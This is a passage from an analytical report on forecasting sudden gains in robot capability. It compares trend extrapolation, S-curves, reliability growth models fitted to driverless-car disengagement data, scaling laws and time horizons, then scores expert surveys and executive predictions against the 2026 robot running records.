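
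### Why early results don't reveal a ceiling

No exponential trend can continue forever, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The most common is the logistic curve:

value = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date when the value reaches half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the formula is almost the same as L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. L and t₀ affect this early part only through the factor L × e^(−kt₀), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can fit the early data as well as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

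The table shows two curves with the same starting value and the same k of 0.5, but with ceilings that differ tenfold.

| Year | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 28.8 |

In year 4 the curves differ by 6%, less than half the usual yearly variation in the running example. The difference becomes obvious around year 8, when the lower curve has already reached a third of its ceiling.

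In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) tried to fit the Gompertz model, an S-shaped curve, to the first two-thirds of the failure records from two driverless-car programmes. His software found no plausible solution for either one. It did find a fit with the full records, but a model without an S shape fitted them better.

S-curves forecast better when the ceiling is known independently of the data. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster can set L to 100% and extend the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures as a straight line. On RoboChallenge, the benchmark of 30 real tabletop tasks, the best success rate rose from 17.7% to 45% in eight months. If the logarithm keeps rising at the same pace, the success rate would reach about 76% after another eight months, in February 2027. Two data points are too few to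 tell whether the pace is steady.

A new technology can also make the old ceiling irrelevant. A perfect S-curve for the speed of ocean liners would not have predicted aircraft. Some models therefore include competition between technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test in which one such model, originally developed for predators and prey, forecast more accurately than logistic curves or an exponential trend. But a forecaster can fit this model only after the new technology has its own performance record.

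### Failures against miles of testing

When engineers test a machine, find a fault and fix it, failures should become rarer as testing accumulates. Reliability growth models turn this idea into a curve. The version named after Duane and Crow is a power law, where T is the total distance tested:

failures so far = a × T^b

current mean distance between failures = T^(1 − b) ÷ (a × b)

If b is below 1, the machine is improving. If b is 0.5, the mean distance between failures grows with the square root of the distance tested, so doubling the mean distance between failures takes four times as much testing.

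The Musa–Okumoto model instead assumes that each failure leads to fixes that cut the failure rate by the same percentage. It follows that each mile of testing adds a constant amount to the mean distance between failures:

current mean distance between failures = starting mean distance + c × T

Both models require a count of failures and the distance driven. California provides these figures for driverless cars because companies that test there must report every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because its software or safety driver determined that it couldn't continue safely.

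Merkel fitted the Musa–Okumoto model to the first two-thirds of the monthly disengagement data from Waymo and Cruise, then compared its forecast with the remaining third. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million test miles in California and Cruise about 141,000. The typical error was 2.9 for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise, only slightly larger than the 2.5 for both when he fitted the model to the whole record. Waymo had more disengagements than the model predicted and Cruise had fewer. This is a fairly easy test, because Merkel forecast the cumulative count, and most of the final total had occurred before the forecast began.

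Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) set a harder test in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They took 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months and, after each one, used several models to predict how far the cars would drive before the next. California publishes only monthly mileage, so they placed the events at random within each month. They then checked whether outcomes that a model gave, say, a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

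Most of the models, including Duane's, were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated. Zhao and colleagues then corrected each model using its own past errors, which removed most of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together. Their best estimate was that Waymo's cars had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. They recommend continually comparing several models, since the most accurate one so far may not remain the most accurate.

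Other researchers found less regular progress. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted both standard growth curves and more flexible ones to California's records, with individual vehicles as the unit. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that this work found improvement at some manufacturers. They reanalysed the data for December 2017 to November 2019 by company and month:

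| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, not distinguishable from zero |

Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent of each other. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not rule out a flat trend in Waymo's rate, which would otherwise appear to be falling. Waymo had the lowest failure rate of the four, so its progress may have slowed because the easier faults were already gone. That would also fit Merkel's result, in which Waymo's later disengagements exceeded the forecast.

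Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, tried the power law on a later group of Waymo cars in San Francisco. Disengagements caused by software faults became more frequent at first, then fell sharply after about six months. A power law can't switch from rising to falling, so it fitted badly, and Jäger and colleagues concluded they couldn't use it to forecast. Disengagements caused by perception faults didn't decline at all.

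Disengagements are hard to interpret partly because they depend on the safety driver as well as the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes fail to take over when they should, and argues that the disengagement rate does not measure safety. Zhao and colleagues add that drivers may pay less attention as the car improves, which would lower the count without making the car safer. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by more than half in both 2018 and 2019, but that trend gave no warning of the 2023 accident that led to the company losing its permits.

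For the worst failures, such as deaths, there may be no curve to extend. Zhao and colleagues cite a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. In their own calculation, someone 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than people would need 69 million miles, while someone 10% sure would need 476 million. These calculations assume that the cars' failure rate stays the same, but a growth curve requires it to change.

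A software update can also break the trend. Zhao and colleagues warn that even a forecasting model with an excellent record can't account for a change made in the latest update until the next failure. Even if the update made the cars ten times better or worse, the forecast would stay the same until they had driven far enough to show it.

The same limitation applies to the desert races, where reliability rose about fortyfold in 19 months. If reliability had grown with the square root of accumulated driving, that gain would have required 1,600 times as much driving. Under the Musa–Okumoto model, about forty times as much could have been enough once the starting distance no longer mattered. A forecaster would have needed the teams' test logs to choose between the two models, and nobody outside the teams had them.

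### Training data instead of test miles

Robots that learn from examples have another possible horizontal axis, the amount of training. A scaling law relates a model's error to the number of demonstrations, the size of the model or the number of different environments in the data. Its usual form is:

error = floor + a × D^(−b)

D is the amount of data, and the floor is the error that more data of the same kind can't remove. To estimate the curve, researchers train several models that differ only in D. They can then forecast the error a model would reach with a larger dataset before paying to collect it, which is harder from a trend over calendar time. But a floor far below the current error is as hard to estimate as the ceiling of an S-curve.

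The amount of data needed for a given improvement depends heavily on the exponent b. If b is 0.3 and the error floor is zero, ten times as much data halves the error. Generalist AI says its failure rate on certain tasks fell from about 36% to 1% between two systems. Data alone could produce that drop only if the company had used about 150,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.3, or 36 times as much with an exponent of 1. The newer model came out five months after its predecessor, so either the curve is steep or the company changed more than the quantity of data.

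Scaling laws work best for averages, as Shah and colleagues found with language models. A robot's buyer cares about individual tasks, so forecasters must also predict success on those tasks from the average error. The exams with language models showed that success may not rise smoothly as average error falls.

A curve fitted to one kind of system may not apply to another. GPT-6 Astra overtook the trained robot models on RoboDojo without any robot training, so its amount of robot data on a graph of success against robot data was zero. No extrapolation from the other models could have predicted its score, although someone who tested language models on robot tasks could have noticed the possibility.

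### How long a system can work before it fails

A time horizon combines ability and reliability in one number. It is usually the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a system completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the measure well known for software tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, include time horizons among the indicators that governments should follow. A forecaster who assumes that the horizon doubles every d years can write:

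horizon in t years = horizon now × 2^(t/d)

For a vehicle with a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is 0.69 times the mean time between failures. The 99% horizon, the longest task the vehicle completes 99 times out of 100, is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. The table expresses earlier results as horizons, assuming 20 mph in the desert and 25 mph on public roads.

| System | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
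|---|---|---|
| Desert vehicles, 2004 | about 5 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Desert vehicles, 2005 | 2 to 3 hours | about 2 minutes |
| Waymo with safety drivers, about 2018 | about 300 hours | about 4 hours |
| GEN-1 folding boxes, 2026, company's claim | 14 minutes | 12 seconds |

The last row treats a run of identical boxes as one long task. This overstates the robot's ability, because the robot starts afresh with each box, whereas an early mistake in a long job can ruin everything that follows. METR's software tasks are harder in the same way, so a driving horizon of 300 hours doesn't mean that a car can do something as difficult as 300 hours of programming.

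Between the desert races, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months. From 2005 to 2018 it doubled about every two years, if desert driving and supervised road testing are comparable at all. Extending the early rate to 2018 would have given a horizon of more than 100 million years. A time horizon is easier to interpret than a failure rate, but extending it is still an exponential forecast, which has the same errors and also can't predict sudden gains.

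Whether a horizon is long enough for useful work depends on the success rate chosen. Requiring 99% success cuts a horizon of 300 hours, which sounds more than sufficient for a taxi, to half a working day. Since extending trends isn't enough, Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators at once and building monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities.

### Signs that a score is about to rise

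An all-or-nothing score can stay near zero while the abilities behind it improve, so a forecaster may learn more from those abilities than from the score. The simplest formula multiplies the success rates of the separate parts:

chance of complete success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Partial-credit scores can substitute for the separate rates when nobody has published them. In the BEHAVIOR results from the Shanghai group, the robot that stored food met 84% of the task's conditions on average but completed the task in one attempt out of ten. About 13 independent conditions, each met 84% of the time, would produce those figures. If that is right, a gain of only 11 points in partial credit, to 95%, should increase complete success fivefold, to 50%.

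The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which researchers deliberately caused errors in three parts of a driverless car's software, two that detect objects and one that works out the car's position. An error in one part could trigger errors in the others, and models that left out this effect fitted the results less well. A single mistake, such as dropping a bag of food, can also leave several conditions unmet. Then 84% partial credit could mean a few disastrous attempts among many good ones, and complete success would rise more gradually than if failures were independent.

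Stanford's test records for the 2005 desert race let us check what a forecast from earlier progress would have predicted. The mean distance between serious failures for Stanford's car, Stanley, rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Extending that growth exponentially to the October race gives 72 miles and a 16% chance of finishing the 132-mile course. A linear extension gives 28 miles and a chance of about 1%. The car then drove 418 miles without a failure. If its true average was 140 miles, near the lowest value consistent with that run, its chance of finishing was 39%. A higher average would have made it likely to finish.

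Stanford's engineers could have made these forecasts at the time, but the public couldn't, because the figures came out only in 2006.

The winning time in the 2026 half-marathon, 50:26, could have been forecast closely from information that was public before the race. The 2025 winner had averaged 66% of its claimed top speed. At 66% of the 10 m/s peak that Unitree had already claimed for H1, a half-marathon takes about 53 minutes, and at the pace of H1's qualifying run it takes 47 minutes. The exponential trend from Cassie pointed to about 2 hours 27 minutes.

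This success deserves some suspicion, because it's easy to choose the right indicator once the result is known. The 66% came from one robot in one race, and the winner in 2026 wasn't a Unitree machine. A fair test would name the indicator and the formula before the race, and do so for several years. Still, both estimates were far closer to the result than the trend was, and used only figures that anyone could have read that week.

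Simulator results predict real performance less reliably for robots that handle objects. Simulated and real scores on RoboDojo correlate moderately, which is enough to suggest which models to test first but not to predict a real success rate.

### Whether, when and how large

The seven methods answer different parts of the question.

| Method | Whether a step will come | When | How large |
|---|---|---|---|
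| Exponential trend | Gives large steps almost no chance once the record is long | Dates a level only if the trend holds | Range too narrow for record-breaking machines |
| Experience curve | Only if a surge in production causes it | When production is due to grow | Yes, but uncertain in a surge |
| S-curve | No | Poor at dating the slowdown in advance | Only if the ceiling is known |
| Reliability growth | Yes, if only complete runs count | From planned test miles | Likely share of runs completed |
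| Scaling law | Only if more data or a larger model causes it | When the data or model is ready | Good for averages, weaker for single tasks |
| Time horizon | No, like any exponential trend | Dates a task length only if doubling holds | Depends heavily on the required success rate |
| Leading indicators | Yes, if the parts are measurable | Often weeks or months ahead | Yes, if the forecaster knows how failures combine |

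Forecasters can combine a reliability curve with the finishing formula for the desert races. The curve gives the mean distance between failures at a future date, and the formula converts that distance into a chance of finishing. Forecasters can then predict a sudden rise in the number of finishers even when reliability improves smoothly. None of the methods can predict the date of a change that left no sign in the earlier data, such as Honor's decision to build a running robot.

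The evidence for these methods is uneven. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of hindcasts support the exponential trend, but it is among the worst methods for anticipating a sudden jump. Tests of reliability growth on driverless cars have given mixed results, and the measure they use depends partly on the safety driver. Leading indicators look the most useful for forecasting sudden gains in robots, but the evidence for them here is one car in 2005 and one race in 2026, both analyzed after the results were known.

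## How well did experts and forecasters predict the sudden gains?

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and researchers from Oxford and Yale asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was for a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". This counted as feasible once a leading, well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and the answers can now be compared with Lightning's half-marathon in April 2026.

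| Survey | Researchers who took part | Response rate | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, of whom 28 answered the question about the race | 21% | 2026 or 2028, depending on the method |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2032 |
| 2023 | 2,778, with about 250 answers per task | 15% | 2033 at the latest |

The 2016 survey has two dates because analysts combined the answers differently. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* uses the median answer, which was ten years. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and got 11.8 years, or early 2028. They also included people they had asked for the probability by a given year instead of a date, and that wording tends to produce later forecasts. For example, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers who were asked for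 a date gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people within 40 years, but those who were asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) shows the 2023 forecast for the race only on a graph, but reports that the typical expected wait was about 3.5 years shorter than in 2022, with a 95% range of 0.3 to 6.8 years. The race was one of seven tasks out of 32 with a statistically significant change, and one or two such results would be expected by chance. Expectations for the other two robot tasks, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, hardly changed.

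### Did Lightning meet the condition?

At its average half-marathon pace, Lightning would run 5 km in about 11:57. Berihu Aregawi ran the distance on a road in 12:49 in 2021, and Joshua Cheptegei ran it on a track in 12:35 in 2020. Lightning's time includes a fall, so it must have run faster than its average for most of the course. The third-placed robot finished the half-marathon in about 53 minutes, or about 12:34 per 5 km. CGTN counts at least four robots that beat the human half-marathon record.

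Nobody held the race that the survey described, though. The robot half-marathon took place alongside a race for people, but Lightning didn't compete against the world's fastest runners. The survey question also doesn't specify how much help the robot may get. Ars Technica's *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record* (2026) repeats a Chinese report that the winner steered itself, but the robot had a map of the course, and handlers stood it up after it fell. A strict judge could insist on a head-to-head race on unfamiliar streets without help.

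Those objections matter less because the survey asked what was feasible. After April 2026, it is hard to argue that a well-funded laboratory couldn't have built a robot to win a 5 km road race within a year. Honor had been making humanoids for only about a year when it won, so by the survey's definition the task was arguably already feasible in the spring of 2025, when the best robot in Beijing took 2 hours 40 minutes to run a half-marathon.

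The median forecast from 2016 was either almost exactly right or about a year late. The averaged curve was two to three years late. The median from 2022 was six or seven years late, even though researchers gave those answers six years closer to the event.

None of the surveys predicted a sudden gain, since the question was when robots would reach a certain speed, not how suddenly their speed would increase. But the 2016 answers imply a probability for the year in which the jump occurred. The median researcher gave a 10% chance by 2021, 50% by 2026 and 90% by 2036. If the probability rose evenly between those dates, someone who still believed these figures in April 2025 should have given about a 14% chance that a robot would reach the required speed within the next year. Reaching it would have meant roughly tripling the 2025 winner's speed, which had practically no chance of happening based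 on the exponential trend from Cassie.

### How the other 2016 forecasts did

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked all 32 milestones, using the researchers' median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each. He counted a milestone as feasible if someone had publicly achieved it by February 2023. Because he allowed a year for the laboratory's work, he tested what the researchers had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey.

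Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

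To see whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, Levermore recalculated the score with every expected wait made longer or shorter:

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

The researchers had therefore judged the overall pace of progress well, but they were less good at judging which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, enough to expect nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. Four of the eight milestones that the researchers gave at least even odds had happened, compared with six of the other 24. They could therefore rank the tasks to some extent, and their score probably understates this ability because Levermore rounded probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

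Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and computer code, and more slowly in robotics and in playing games. The evidence for robotics was thin, because only three milestones needed a physical robot and the researchers had given only one of them about an even chance of being met by then. That milestone was folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. They hadn't expected the other two, the race and the LEGO task, to reach even odds until 2026.

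The laundry forecast was clearly too early. The median date was around the end of 2021, and by 2022 researchers had moved it to 2027. Physical Intelligence's robots now fold laundry, but the company compares their speed with its own earlier model's, not with shop staff's. The LEGO milestone requires a robot without specialised hardware to assemble any set from its instructions, but the question doesn't specify how many sets would be enough. Of the two robot forecasts that can be judged, one was about right and the other was at least several years too early.

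### Why the later survey did worse

Alexander also graded the 2022 answers and found them much too cautious. Nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected, and none had come later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, an AI program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 was that AI wouldn't play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

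The researchers also did badly on milestones that were still in the future, so any confusion over being asked about past events doesn't fully explain their errors. The judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected tasks to be solved and the order in which they were solved.

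He suggests that people often answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem. If they give the same number whenever someone asks, their predicted date slips by a year every year. Across all the milestones, the median date slipped by three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For the race, the median answer was ten years in both surveys, so the predicted date slipped by the full six years.

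In 2016, the median forecast was ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. By 2022, half of all the medians were exactly five years, including those for eight of these 15. The median for the race was still ten years, which moved its expected date back from 2026 to 2032. Freethink's *Bipedal robot completes 5K after learning to run* describes Cassie as the first two-legged robot to finish an outdoor 5 km. Cassie took 53 minutes in 2021, four times as long as the fastest people take. This may have given the researchers a reason to move the date back, since anyone who expected steady progress from there would have thought 2026 was much too soon.

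The 2016 success is less impressive because nearly half of the milestones were forecast to take ten years, so some were likely to happen close to 2026. Only 28 people answered the question about the race, and the whole survey was designed to take 12 minutes. Grace and colleagues recruited machine-learning researchers, not specialists in legged robots, so most respondents probably knew little about motors or cooling.

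Researchers also disagree widely, which a single median date hides. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers from 2023 about when AI could fully automate a shop assistant's job. Asked how likely it was that this would be possible by 2043, the middle half of the researchers gave answers from 30% to 90%. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of opinion along with the median date.

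People's answers also change over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared the 2019 answers of 49 people with the answers they had given in 2016. In 2016, the group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2062. In 2019, they moved that date to 2076. A change of that size could be chance in such a small group, but several shorter-term forecasts in the same study moved earlier instead. For example, researchers in 2019 expected a robot to assemble any LEGO set sooner than those in 2016 had.

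### Driverless cars

Some predictions about driverless cars were too optimistic, and others were too pessimistic. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic to explain why they thought computers would struggle to replace drivers. A person making the turn takes in so much information that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone working out the rules for it. They were academics with nothing obvious to gain from the prediction.

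Levy and Murnane were right that driving is hard to reduce to written rules, but programmers didn't have to write them all. Within about a year, Stanley was learning from its own sensor data what a road looked like, and in 2007 six vehicles drove through DARPA's mock city in moving traffic. Levy and Murnane had judged the difficulty of the task by the method they knew, so their argument became much weaker when engineers used a different one.

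Companies made the opposite mistake:

- In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, three years after that date.
- In August 2016 Ford said that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. It stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its driverless system, in 2022 and never launched the car.
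- In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none.

These people knew far more about the engineering than the public did, but they also had to attract investors and recruit staff, so their dates may have been goals more than forecasts. Brin was only three years out, which is fairly good for a new technology, but his prediction would be much less accurate if "ordinary people" meant people in most cities rather than just one.

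Rodney Brooks, the iRobot co-founder who later dismissed the humanoid half-marathon, was far more cautious. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. He argued that people mistake a successful demonstration for a product that is nearly ready. He expected no big American city to have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area.

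Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, eight years before the earliest date Brooks had predicted. Passengers sometimes have to walk to a suitable stopping place, so a strict reader could say they don't have a completely free choice of location, but most people would probably call it a driverless taxi service. Brooks was right that deployment would take longer than the companies said, but he overestimated how much longer.

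Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to drive a truck by 2027. Grace and colleagues report that those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones suggests that the later dates were reasonable.

### A correct prediction about the 100 metres

In October 2025 Wang Chuang, who runs a business division at the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, predicted that a robot would beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games. He said robots could improve rapidly once manufacturers optimised them for a specific task such as running (Peng, 2025, *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*).

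On the first day of the Games in August 2026, two robots beat the time Wang had named, finishing in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, according to Scientific American. Wang had also specified the event and the year, so his prediction was clearly right. His reason held up too, since the record-breaking robots were stripped-down machines built for little besides running.

Wang correctly predicted a gain that the earlier trend put ten years further away. The fastest humanoid at the 2025 Games ran the distance in about 20 seconds. An exponential trend from Cassie's 2022 record through that result gives about 18.7 seconds for August 2026 and doesn't reach Bolt's speed until late 2036.

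But Wang had a commercial interest in what he was predicting. AgiBot sells humanoids, and stories about record-breaking robots help the whole industry attract customers and investors, even when another company's robot wins. An executive gets publicity for a bold claim and seldom loses much if it proves wrong. Wang also gave no probability, so readers couldn't tell whether he thought the result was almost certain or only a little more likely than not.

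Successful predictions are also easier to find afterwards than failed ones. If 20 executives each make a bold claim with a 10% chance of coming true, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be right, and reporters will probably remember that one. A single success therefore can't show whether Wang had unusual insight or was lucky. A list of everything AgiBot's executives predicted in 2025, with the outcomes, would be much better evidence.

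There is reason to think Wang's prediction wasn't only luck. Someone at a robot company could see how little the 2025 sprinters had been adapted for racing (Unitree, for example, had raced an unmodified H1) and might have heard what competitors were planning. Wang may not have needed secret information to work out that a purpose-built machine could go much faster, though doubling the speed within a year was still a lot to expect.

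### Forecasting websites and panels

Forecasting websites partly avoid the selection problem because they keep every prediction. On Metaculus, users give probabilities for events, the site scores them once the outcome is known, and its combined forecast gives more weight to people with better records. The forecaster Vasco Grilo collected the site's results on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, and compared them with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before.

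According to Alexander, Metaculus beat the formula by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 points on all questions. Its forecasters added information about AI, but their advantage was only about 70% as large as on all questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or the site's users may have known less about AI than about other subjects. Grilo's category also covers all of AI, including questions about when companies would release language models, so it isn't a good measure of how well people forecast robots.

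*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes another approach, monthly surveys that record numerical forecasts from experts and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with strong forecasting records, and a recent round was about robotics. Because different groups answer the same questions, researchers will be able to compare specialists with good general forecasters once the outcomes are known. Levermore wanted that comparison for the 2016 survey, but only one group had answered it.

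### Did people do better than the trend?

For the two running milestones, human judgement was closer than a trend fitted to earlier results:

| Milestone | When it happened | Human forecast | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the 5 km road record | April 2026 | 2026 or 2028 (2016 survey); 2032 (2022 survey) | 2037 |
| Bolt's 100 m record | August 2026 | 2026 (Wang) | 2036 |

The trends had the advantage of including results from 2025, but even the 2022 survey's overcautious forecast was closer for the 5 km. However, each trend is based on only two results, so beating it doesn't take much skill. Grace and colleagues point out that experts did worse than simple extrapolations in politics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared the two over many years. They hoped that AI researchers would do better because progress in many technologies is regular and averaging many people's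 forecasts usually improves accuracy. Neither reason would help much in predicting a sudden jump in running speed.

Engineering knowledge seems to have helped Wang but not the car companies. A sprint record needs only one successful run, whereas a taxi service also has to cope with rare situations. In the 2010s the companies hadn't driven far enough to know how many of these there were, so their engineers could see how quickly they were fixing known faults but not how many they had yet to find.
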